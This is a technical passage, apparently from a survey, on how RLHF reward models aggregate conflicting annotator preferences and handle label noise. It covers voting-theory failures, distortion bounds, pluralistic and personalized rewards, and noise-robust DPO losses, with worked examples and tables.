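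Fitting such a model to real choices can rank the less popular type of response first when the majority splits its vote between similar responses. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer one type of response and 40 percent prefer another. Each list contains two responses of the first type and one of the second, and annotators who prefer the first type choose between its two responses at random. The three responses then receive 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices. To match these shares, the reward model gives the second type a score that is ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher. If the annotators had compared one response of each type, the first type would have scored ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher.

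Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to answer concisely and GPT-4 more informatively. They tested two setups, and in both a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's responses. When each comparison contained one response from each model, the reward model correctly scored GPT-4's responses higher on new data. But it scored GPT-3.5's higher when each list contained one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. If the annotators who prefer GPT-4 split evenly among its three responses, this reversal occurs whenever they make up less than 75 percent of all annotators.

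Standard reward modeling and DPO have this problem only when annotators choose from more than two responses. Splitting full rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, avoids it. An annotator who prefers the first type ranks both of its responses above the third, so each pair keeps its 60 to 40 split.

Some other methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, and scores a response by the logarithm of its probability under the policy. If 60 percent of annotators prefer one type of response to another, each response of the preferred type should be 1.5 times as likely as each response of the other type. But if there are 10 possible responses of the preferred type and 100 of the other, the policy produces the preferred type only 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that this share approaches zero as the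 number of responses of the other type grows.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda result assumes that each response has its own score. When the same parameters determine every response's score, a reward model can violate unanimity, the condition called weak Pareto in Arrow's theorem.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses, even when every annotator ranks every response. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example that shows the mechanism with only one annotator. Here is a version with two features, length and accuracy.

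| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to the annotator (0.1 × length + accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator cares ten times as much about accuracy as about length, and ranks the responses a, c, b. But a differs from the other two almost entirely in length, so two of the three comparisons seem to show that longer is better. The third, between b and c, is about accuracy, but the difference is so small that getting it wrong barely increases the loss. If training limits the total size of the weights, the best fit puts almost all the weight on length. The reward model then ranks b above c, even though the only preference between them in the data is for c.

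Disagreement between annotators keeps a reward model's weights small, as an explicit limit on them would. If two groups disagree about a pair of responses, a large score gap in either direction produces a heavy loss on one group's labels. In Ge and colleagues' example, two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs among six responses, and the fitted model misranks the one pair on which they agree.

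A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their examples for polynomials of degree d use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a weighted sum and 112 for degree 10. They construct the responses for a reward model fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't show that a large reward model is likely to fail on ordinary data.

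Majority labels do not solve this problem either. For weighted sums of features, Ge and colleagues show that fitting to majority labels recovers a ranking that agrees with every majority, if some set of weights can produce one. Otherwise, the ranking can contradict a unanimous preference, and they prove that every rule using only the direction of each majority can fail in this way. Their own rule also uses which preferences are unanimous. It considers only the rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From these, it keeps the ones whose first-place response has the most majority wins, then does the same for second place, and so on. This is efficient to compute, but it replaces the usual loss with a different procedure.

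Hollender and Kraiczy change the data rather than the loss. They prove that, under some further assumptions, rewards that are weighted sums of features respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in every direction of the feature space equally often. Large differences in length could then no longer outweigh a small difference in accuracy. Real comparisons won't meet this condition on their own, so a developer would have to select or reweight them. Even then, the reward model can overrule majorities.

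Complete agreement is rare among many annotators, so these failures matter most when there are only a few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy are thinking of methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons. If each principle counts as a voter, a violation of unanimity means that a response can receive a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

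### When standard training respects majorities

RLHF works well in practice even though it violates many of the conditions that voting theorists consider basic. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, though different annotators may judge different pairs and the labels may contain cycles. They then prove that the standard fit ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and recovers the full majority ranking if one exists.

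With one label per pair, every recorded preference probability is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rules are the same. Among n responses, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins, which no other response can match. If the labels follow a complete ranking, the responses have n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to zero wins, and the fitted reward model ranks them in that order.

However, a "majority" in this theorem is a single vote. The table shows how often each result occurs when a different, randomly chosen annotator from the second group judges each pair among D, E and F.

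| Result of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| D wins both its comparisons | 36% |
| E wins both its comparisons | 36% |
| F wins both its comparisons | 4% |
| The labels form a cycle | 24% |

D is the Condorcet winner in the group but the winner in the labels only 36 percent of the time, no more often than E. The theorem guarantees only that the reward model follows the labels it has, which may not match the majority of annotators.

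The assumption that every pair has a label also fits some datasets better than others. Many contain only one comparison per prompt, so the labels for a prompt cannot conflict. Xiao and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues' data, which have several responses per prompt. But those labels come from rankings, so if only one contractor judged a prompt, the theorem implies only that the fit can recover that contractor's ranking.

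The theorem also requires each response to have its own score. A reward model trained on many prompts is given similar pairs labeled by different people. If its features do not distinguish these pairs, it fits the average of their labels, as Dong and colleagues showed in their analysis of indistinguishable responses. The averages can again lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even though each pair has only one label, and the ranking can again match Borda's. In the example, E averages 1.3 wins over many such sets of labels, and D averages 1.2.

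Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of labeling. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This method uses real majorities and would put D first for the second group. It would also train the reward model on the six-to-four vote for D over E as if it were unanimous.

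## What pooled comparisons hide, and rewards that keep groups apart

A six-to-four vote does not show who was in the majority or how much the outcome mattered to anyone. A developer who wants to serve people well on average needs to know how much it mattered, but cannot learn this from comparisons alone, even when they contain no cycles.

### Identical choices, different stakes

Suppose each of the ten annotators could rate responses A, B and C from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal). This rating is the response's *utility* to that annotator. The table gives three sets of utilities that fit the annotators' rankings.

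| Annotators | Ranking | Case 1: A, B, C | Case 2: A, B, C | Case 3: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | 1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1, 0.9, 0 |
| 4 | C, A, B | 0.9, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 1 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0, 1, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0, 1, 0.1 |
| Average | | **0.76**, 0.24, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.56, **0.90** | 0.76, **0.88**, 0.42 |

All three cases produce the same thirty labels, so a method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in each. But A has the highest average utility in case 1, C in case 2 and B in case 3. A standard reward model ranks A first, and in case 2 choosing A gives people less than half the utility they could have had.

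More labels would not help, and neither would more careful annotators, since these ten never make mistakes. With two responses, a developer could choose by coin flip and be sure of half the best possible average, but that guarantee gets worse as responses are added. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) cites earlier results showing that, with m responses, even randomized methods given unlimited noise-free comparisons can fall short of the best average by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m.

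The same problem arises with a single annotator if training has to trade some prompts off against others. Suppose a careful way of answering is worth 0.9 on every prompt, and a quick one is worth 1 on 60 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest. The annotator prefers the quick answer 60 percent of the time, although its average value is only 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the careful one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only such choices can always find the model that a person likes best among those that training could produce. The paper also tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that performance on some steadily got worse. DPO was making trade-offs between prompts without any data on which mattered more.

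### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not given to the reward model. It includes the annotators' identities, the instructions they followed and their passing errors of judgment.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

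Suppose that 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 0.05 in utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 1. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. But 80 percent of users choose the response that leaves it out, so a reward model scores that response higher by ln 4, or about 1.39 points.

Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a reward model ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random errors may well fit this description, but the Pell Grant example does not, because users differ much more about the grant than about other content.

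When a reward model ranks responses by Borda score, each person adds to a response's score the share of alternatives they like less than that response. This share cannot exceed one, however much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this limit can also be an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

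Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the data receives no information about which criterion each annotator used.

To deal with this, they developed *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). When an annotator chooses y over y′, the loss is

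−log Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If annotators disagree about a response, the model can fit their choices by widening its distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A developer can then rank responses by their average score or, more cautiously, by a score near the bottom of the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile.

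The reward models were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. For each prompt, each model scored one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
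| Bell curve, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not reduce the problem by itself. When responses were ranked by average score, the distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from ranking by the first percentile, which penalizes responses that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. This change lowered the bell-curve version's accuracy on helpfulness by two points but did not reduce the other version's.

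The distributions also helped detect the conflict. In the bell-curve version, differences between responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness labels, 77 percent with harmlessness labels and only 53 percent with both. A developer could use a low figure as a warning that a dataset mixes criteria or groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. A method that penalizes disagreement also has a drawback in other settings. Users disagree more about the Pell Grant than about general advice, so the method could suppress information about the grant too.

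### How much average utility can be lost

Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency reveals something about how much they care. A person with a slight preference for y will often choose y′ by mistake, while a person with a strong one rarely will. Gölz and colleagues measure how far this helps. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows an individual Bradley-Terry model:

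probability of choosing y over y′ = σ(η(u(y) − u(y′)))

Here u is that person's utility and η measures how closely choices follow it. (Gölz and colleagues call this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) At η = 5, a person chooses the better response 62 percent of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1 and 99 percent of the time when they differ by 1. As η grows, the noise in choices disappears, and the strength of a preference can no longer be inferred from them.

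The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method's policy achieves. This ratio is for the worst possible population and assumes unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable. At η = 5, suppose that about 20 percent of people assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response, while the rest assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other response. Every comparison then splits evenly, because the minority's strong preference for a balances the majority's weak preference against it. But a's average utility is 0.20, while every other response's is 0.08. With many responses, a method that relies only on these comparisons has almost no chance of finding a, so the average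 utility it achieves is lower than a's by a factor of about 2.5. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50 percent.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

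D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

The limit is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 5.00 for η = 10. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average, achieves this limit, but standard reward-based training does not.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on moving from the starting model | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(η) | D(η) |
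| RLHF and DPO | At most D(η)², and at least about η when η is large | Can grow exponentially with η |

The proof for Nash learning is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so a utility gap of d moves a person's choice probability away from one half by at most (η/4)·d and at least (σ(η) − ½)·d. It follows that

policy's win rate − ½ ≤ (η/4) · (policy's average utility) − (σ(η) − ½) · (rival's average utility)

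The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the one with the highest average utility. The right-hand side therefore cannot be negative, so the best average utility is at most D(η) = (η/4)/(σ(η) − ½) times the Nash policy's.

The exponential result for RLHF comes from an example with three responses, a, b and c. Let η be 10, and suppose that all but 2 people in 10,000 assign a utility of 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. The other two assign 1 to b and 0 to a and c. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins about 2.5 in 10,000 of its comparisons with c, while a wins about 2.2. If c appears in the data about 25,000 times as often as a or b, this advantage outweighs the majority's preference for a over b, and the reward model ranks b above a. Now suppose that the starting model almost never produces c and that the KL limit keeps c rare. Training can then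 only shift probability between a and b, and it shifts it to b. The average utility is 0.0002, whereas producing a would have achieved 0.1.

This example requires training data full of a response that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do so badly when the comparisons come from the starting model's own responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, responds to the exponential bound by analyzing RLHF with clipped rewards, which limit how extreme a score can be. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. All these bounds describe worst cases, so they do not show how much utility a typical population loses.

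### What a second comparison reveals

Anonymous labels also hide who disagrees with whom. Halpern and colleagues note that an even split can come from two groups with strong opposing views or from a population that does not care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how forced choices add to this ambiguity by hiding ties. Asking the same annotator twice and allowing "no preference" as an answer would help distinguish the two cases, because an annotator with a strong view would repeat the choice, while an indifferent one would often change it or decline to choose.

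Two different questions to the same person can reveal even more. Imagine two populations. In the first, half the people want long responses and half want short ones. In the second, half want formal responses and half want informal ones. Annotators compare two pairs of responses:

1. long and formal, or short and informal
2. long and informal, or short and formal

Both populations split evenly on both pairs, so one comparison per person cannot distinguish them. Two comparisons per person would show that everyone in the first population picks the same length both times, while everyone in the second picks the long response once and the short response once.

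*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Two comparisons per person are then enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. One comparison per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

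Under the same assumptions, one ordinary comparison per person is enough to identify the response with the highest average utility, but not how unequally people benefit from it. This is consistent with the earlier examples because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size. That assumption rules out populations where some people have much more at stake than others, as in the Pell Grant example.

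Choices among three responses provide similar information. In the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", every pair of words can split people evenly, just as three unrelated words might. But when people choose among all three, "dog" gets half the votes, which shows that "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when utilities follow a joint normal distribution, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise probabilities, whereas best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. Distributional preference learning avoids this problem by assuming that the scores of different responses vary independently, so it cannot show which responses appeal to the same people.

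Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds for RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods use only the totals for each pair. To do better, a method has to use how each person's answers relate to one another, so the developer must record which labels came from the same person.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If a developer knows or can infer the groups, it can fit a separate reward r_g to each group g. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) then trains one policy for the group that it serves worst. The objective is to maximize

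(lowest average of r_g(y) over all groups g) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the paper's small experiment, one group preferred positive text and another preferred concise text, and the trained model produced text that was both positive and concise. This is an easy case because a single response can satisfy both groups.

For the ten annotators, with the utilities from case 1 and no KL penalty, the best policy under this objective gives A 44 percent of the time, B 47 percent and C 9 percent. Each of the three groups has an average utility of 0.48. Always giving A would raise the overall average to 0.76, but the two annotators who rank it last would have a utility of 0. The objective also doesn't depend on group size, so the policy would be the same if only one person in a thousand ranked B first.

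The result depends heavily on how the developer groups the annotators, even when their preferences stay the same. If the developer puts the six who prefer C to A into one group, the best policy now gives A 64 percent of the time and C 36 percent, and never gives B, the first choice of two annotators.

Scores are also hard to compare between groups. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores does not change any choice that its reward model predicts, but it could ensure that the group never counts as the worst off. Measuring each group's *regret*, its shortfall from the best it could have had, removes the effect of such an addition. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across groups. The scale of each group's scores still matters, since a group whose members choose more consistently will tend to have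 larger score gaps. A related method, EM-DPO, infers the preference types and learns a policy for each.

Even if we knew everyone's utilities, we would still have to choose how to combine them, including whether to favor more equal outcomes. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average, but *Nash welfare*, which multiplies utilities together, is higher for the first because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

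### A set of rewards that matches the population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the population. The method does not require annotators' identities or predefined groups. If 60 percent of people prefer y to y′, reward models with 60 percent of the total weight should score y higher. Each reward model has its own policy, so a developer could sample from these policies or show a user several responses. The paper proves that on the order of 1/ε reward models are enough for an average error of ε.

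For the ten annotators, three rewards with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 reproduce all the preference probabilities exactly, including the cycle. The three rewards are the annotators' own rankings. No other mix of rankings fits, because the probabilities around the cycle add up to 2, the maximum for any mix.

Several mixes usually fit equally well. For example, the following group has exactly the same preference probabilities as the earlier group that ranked D, E and F.

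| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D | E | F |
| 3 | E | F | D |
| 1 | E | D | F |
| 1 | F | D | E |

A calibrated set could therefore include a reward that ranks F first, although nobody in the original group did. Rewards can match the population's choices on every pair without corresponding to real people, so a developer should be careful about treating them as the views of actual groups.

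### Giving different people different responses

Max-min training gives all users the same policy, which can't fully satisfy everyone when their preferences conflict. A system that knows something about its users can avoid some of these conflicts. Suppose that half of users value only response y and half value only y′. Any single policy has an average utility of one half, but a system that can tell the two types apart can give everyone the response they want.

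*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for users who belong to several known groups at once, such as an age group and a region. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, most of them with very little data. The method instead trains one policy that takes group membership as input. The aim is that, within each group, no fixed policy beats it by more than a small margin on average. As data accumulate, the distortion bound for every group approaches D(η), the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. One comparison per person is enough because the system observes people's groups rather than inferring them.

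Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using separate ratings to measure utility directly. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which means its members got roughly 93 percent rather than 78 percent of the utility that the best fixed policy for their group would have given them. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, which contribute fewer comparisons, and it covers only the groups the developer names in advance.

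Personalized rewards go further and treat each user separately. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that share most of the learning across users. One approach learns several common rewards r₁, r₂, … from everyone's data. It then estimates a user's weights w₁, w₂, … from a handful of their choices and scores a response y for that user as w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + ….

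Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalized rewards can help users with minority preferences without making the system worse for anyone else. If 60 percent of people like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, each group can get the style it prefers. The paper cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over non-personalized models on LaMP, a personalization benchmark, but that figure covers personalized models in general, so it does not show how much personalized rewards contribute.

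Gârbacea also acknowledges that a system that learns what a user likes may shield them from other views, hold them to preferences they would otherwise outgrow, or learn how to manipulate them. The paper proposes *bounded personalization*, in which the system adapts to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone. This works well for matters such as tone and level of detail, where one user's choice has little effect on others. But people also disagree about what the limits should be, and a developer cannot settle that disagreement by giving each person different limits.

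## What noisy labels do to the learned scores

All learned rewards, including personalized ones, rely on recorded choices, which don't always match what the annotator wanted. An annotator who prefers response y may record y′ because they misread y, lost concentration or clicked by accident. These random slips are one kind of *label noise*, which is any difference between a recorded choice and the annotator's settled preference. Another kind is systematic bias, such as when an annotator picks the longer or more flattering of two answers, then regrets it after checking the facts. Disagreement between annotators is not label noise if each person's recorded choice matches their own settled preference.

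If nine annotators choose y and a tenth chooses y′, the tenth may have slipped, been swayed by flattery, or sincerely preferred y′, which is not an error. The label looks the same in all three cases. Slips partly cancel out over many labels, but a bias shifts them in the same direction every time, so more labels only reinforce it in the reward model.

### How noisy preference data are

Agreement rates between annotators are the most common evidence of label noise, but they do not measure it directly. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on 72.6 percent of pairs. That figure would result if every pair had one right answer and each annotator made mistakes about 16 percent of the time, or if annotators made no mistakes but were unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

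Published estimates of label noise are often high. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the usual range at 20 to 40 percent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabeled data, to estimate the noise in five datasets.

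| Dataset | What the labels record | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings of single responses | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings of single responses | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings of single responses | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choices between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP | Choices between two responses | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier's predictions confidently contradict it, so the 39 percent figure for HH-RLHF does not measure how often annotators chose wrongly. The figure also appears to be a share of responses, not of comparisons, because Pan and colleagues define a sample as a prompt with one response. A classifier that is given one response at a time has no information about the alternative. A good response that lost to an even better one would therefore look mislabeled, although the annotator chose correctly. This may explain why the two datasets of choices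 look so much noisier than the three datasets of ratings.

Another approach is to measure how well people's choices can be predicted. For *The State of HUMAINE*, a report from the research recruitment company Prolific, people in the UK and US talked to two anonymous chatbots about a topic of their own and picked the better one. The study collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. Predictions based on the conversations were right about 66 percent of the time, and several attempts to do better failed. Using an AI judge that read both conversations changed the accuracy by about one percentage point. Using features that a language model had proposed to explain people's choices made predictions slightly worse when the model scored those features without knowing which chatbot had won.

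The other 34 percent, which Prolific does not call noise, may reflect qualities of the conversations that the measurements missed, or people's own inconsistency. Real disagreement would have the same effect. If every pair divides people 66 to 34, no predictor that sees only the conversations can be right more than 66 percent of the time. Prolific also notes that a single factor explains 65 percent of the variation in people's ratings, and doubts that the match between 65 and 66 is a coincidence. But a share of variation and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities, so the match is weak evidence for a natural limit.

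The same votes show a small bias toward flattery. When a response was one standard deviation more flattering than its rival, its odds of winning were 1.33 times as high. Differences between models accounted for about 60 percent of this effect. Adjusting for each model's overall strength reduced the multiplier to 1.12, which is enough to turn an even split into 53 to 47. Longer responses had no advantage. These figures are approximate because an AI judge scored the flattery. Some people may also want praise even on reflection, in which case their choices are preferences and not noise.

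### Random flips shrink score gaps

When data is plentiful, randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores rather than create differences that do not exist.

Let ε be the flip rate, the chance that a slip reverses a label. A recorded choice of y comes either from an annotator who prefers y and did not slip, or from one who prefers y′ and did. If P is the true preference probability, then

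recorded probability = (1 − ε) · P + ε · (1 − P) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

A flip rate of 20 percent therefore moves every probability 40 percent of the way toward one half. For the ten annotators, the preference for A over B falls from 0.8 to 0.68, and its log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75.

As long as ε is below one half, the noise doesn't reverse any majority or change the Borda ranking, because it moves every win rate toward one half by the same proportion. If the ten annotators compare every pair equally often, a standard reward model still ranks the responses A, C, B, but A's lead over C falls from 0.27 to 0.16.

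Label noise shrinks strong preferences the most. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the log-odds cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, even if everyone prefers the same response. A 99 percent preference drops from log-odds of 4.60 to 1.35, while a 60 percent preference drops only from 0.41 to 0.24. This uneven shrinkage also violates the additive assumption. If three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, their log-odds sum to zero around the loop, but flipping 20 percent of the labels makes the sum 0.15. Labeling errors can therefore make preferences that fit a single score perfectly appear inconsistent with one.

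These results hold only if the flip rate is the same in both directions. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give a more general formula in which the rate depends on which response the annotator really prefers. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer a plain response to a flattering one, but 30 percent of that group choose the flattering one anyway, while 10 percent of the other annotators make the opposite mistake. The plain response receives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46 percent of the labels, so the bias reverses the majority, and collecting more labels would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order.

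### How too few labels create false gaps

Even when annotators make no mistakes, a small sample can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose a population is evenly split between two responses, so that their scores should be equal. A sample of 100 labels divides exactly 50 to 50 only 8 percent of the time. The standard error of the log-odds, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

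1 / √(n · P · (1 − P))

where n is the number of labels. For 100 labels and an even split, it is 1/√25 = 0.2. More than a third of the time, the fit gives one of the two responses a lead of at least 0.2. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error.

Randomly flipping labels leaves an even split even on average, but it makes real differences harder to tell from sampling error. A flip rate of 20 percent cuts a small gap to 60 percent of its size and leaves the standard error almost unchanged, so detecting the gap takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. At a flip rate of 40 percent, it takes 25 times as many. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound for language models with the same dependence on the flip rate.

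The problem is more extreme when each pair has only one label. The standard loss, −log σ(gap), keeps falling however large the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses becomes. A model flexible enough to fit every label separately would therefore push every gap toward infinity, even when the label is wrong.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons determine the first gap quite accurately. If the first response wins the single comparison, which happens with probability 0.73, its fitted lead over the third becomes infinite when it should be 1. If it loses, which happens with probability 0.27, the third response's fitted score ends up infinitely far above the first's.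 A policy trained to maximize these scores would then always give the third response, whose true score is 0.

In real reward models, score gaps stay finite because training stops early and the same parameters score many responses. The tendency toward infinite gaps is still visible in practice, and Zhu and colleagues connect it to Ouyang and colleagues' finding that reward models can overfit after a single pass through the data. DPO shares this flaw because its loss has the same form.

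### Correcting for a known flip rate

Several repairs start from an assumed flip rate. The simplest is *label smoothing*, which treats each label as only probably correct. Write ℓ(y, y′) for the standard loss when the annotator chose y over y′. The smoothed loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(y, y′) + ε · ℓ(y′, y)

Label smoothing applied to DPO is called *conservative DPO*, or cDPO. Smoothing stops a single label from producing an infinite gap. With ε at 0.2, for example, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With plentiful data, however, smoothing further shrinks gaps that flipped labels have already shrunk. Flips reduce the ten annotators' preference for A over B from 0.8 to 0.68, and smoothing then reduces the learned probability to 0.61.

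Ray Chowdhury and colleagues remove this bias with *robust DPO*, or rDPO, which subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(y, y′) − ε · ℓ(y′, y)] / (1 − 2ε)

If mistakes flip a fraction ε of the labels, this loss equals, on average, the standard loss on the correct labels. In the example, the learned probability becomes (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8, which is the true value.

The correction assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and that it is the same for every pair. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation. Overestimating ε can push the corrected probability above 1. An assumed rate of 35 percent, for example, would give (0.68 − 0.35)/0.3 = 1.1, and the gap would grow without limit. The subtracted term also makes it riskier to train on a pair with only one label, because the loss keeps falling at a steady rate as the gap grows, whereas the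 standard loss flattens out.

Wang and colleagues use a different formula. For a gap d between the chosen and rejected responses, their loss is

−log[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the recorded label when slips occur at rate ε. It too recovers the true probability of 0.8. It also usefully limits the influence of labels that look badly wrong. When the model already strongly disagrees with a label, the gradient fades and the label has little effect on training, whereas the standard loss has its largest gradients on those labels.

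The table compares the gaps that each loss would learn with ε set to 0.2. The correct gap for A over B is 1.39.

| Loss | Gap from many labels, 68% of them for A | Gap from a single label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.75 | Infinite |
| Smoothed | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 1.39 | Infinite |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.39 | Infinite |

Wang and colleagues tested all four losses by flipping labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They trained reward models and used each one to pick the best of 20 responses. They also trained policies with the corresponding DPO losses. GPT-5 compared the resulting responses with those of the starting model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the win rates in percent.

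| Loss | Reward model, no added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | DPO, no added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Smoothed | 80.7 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 79.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

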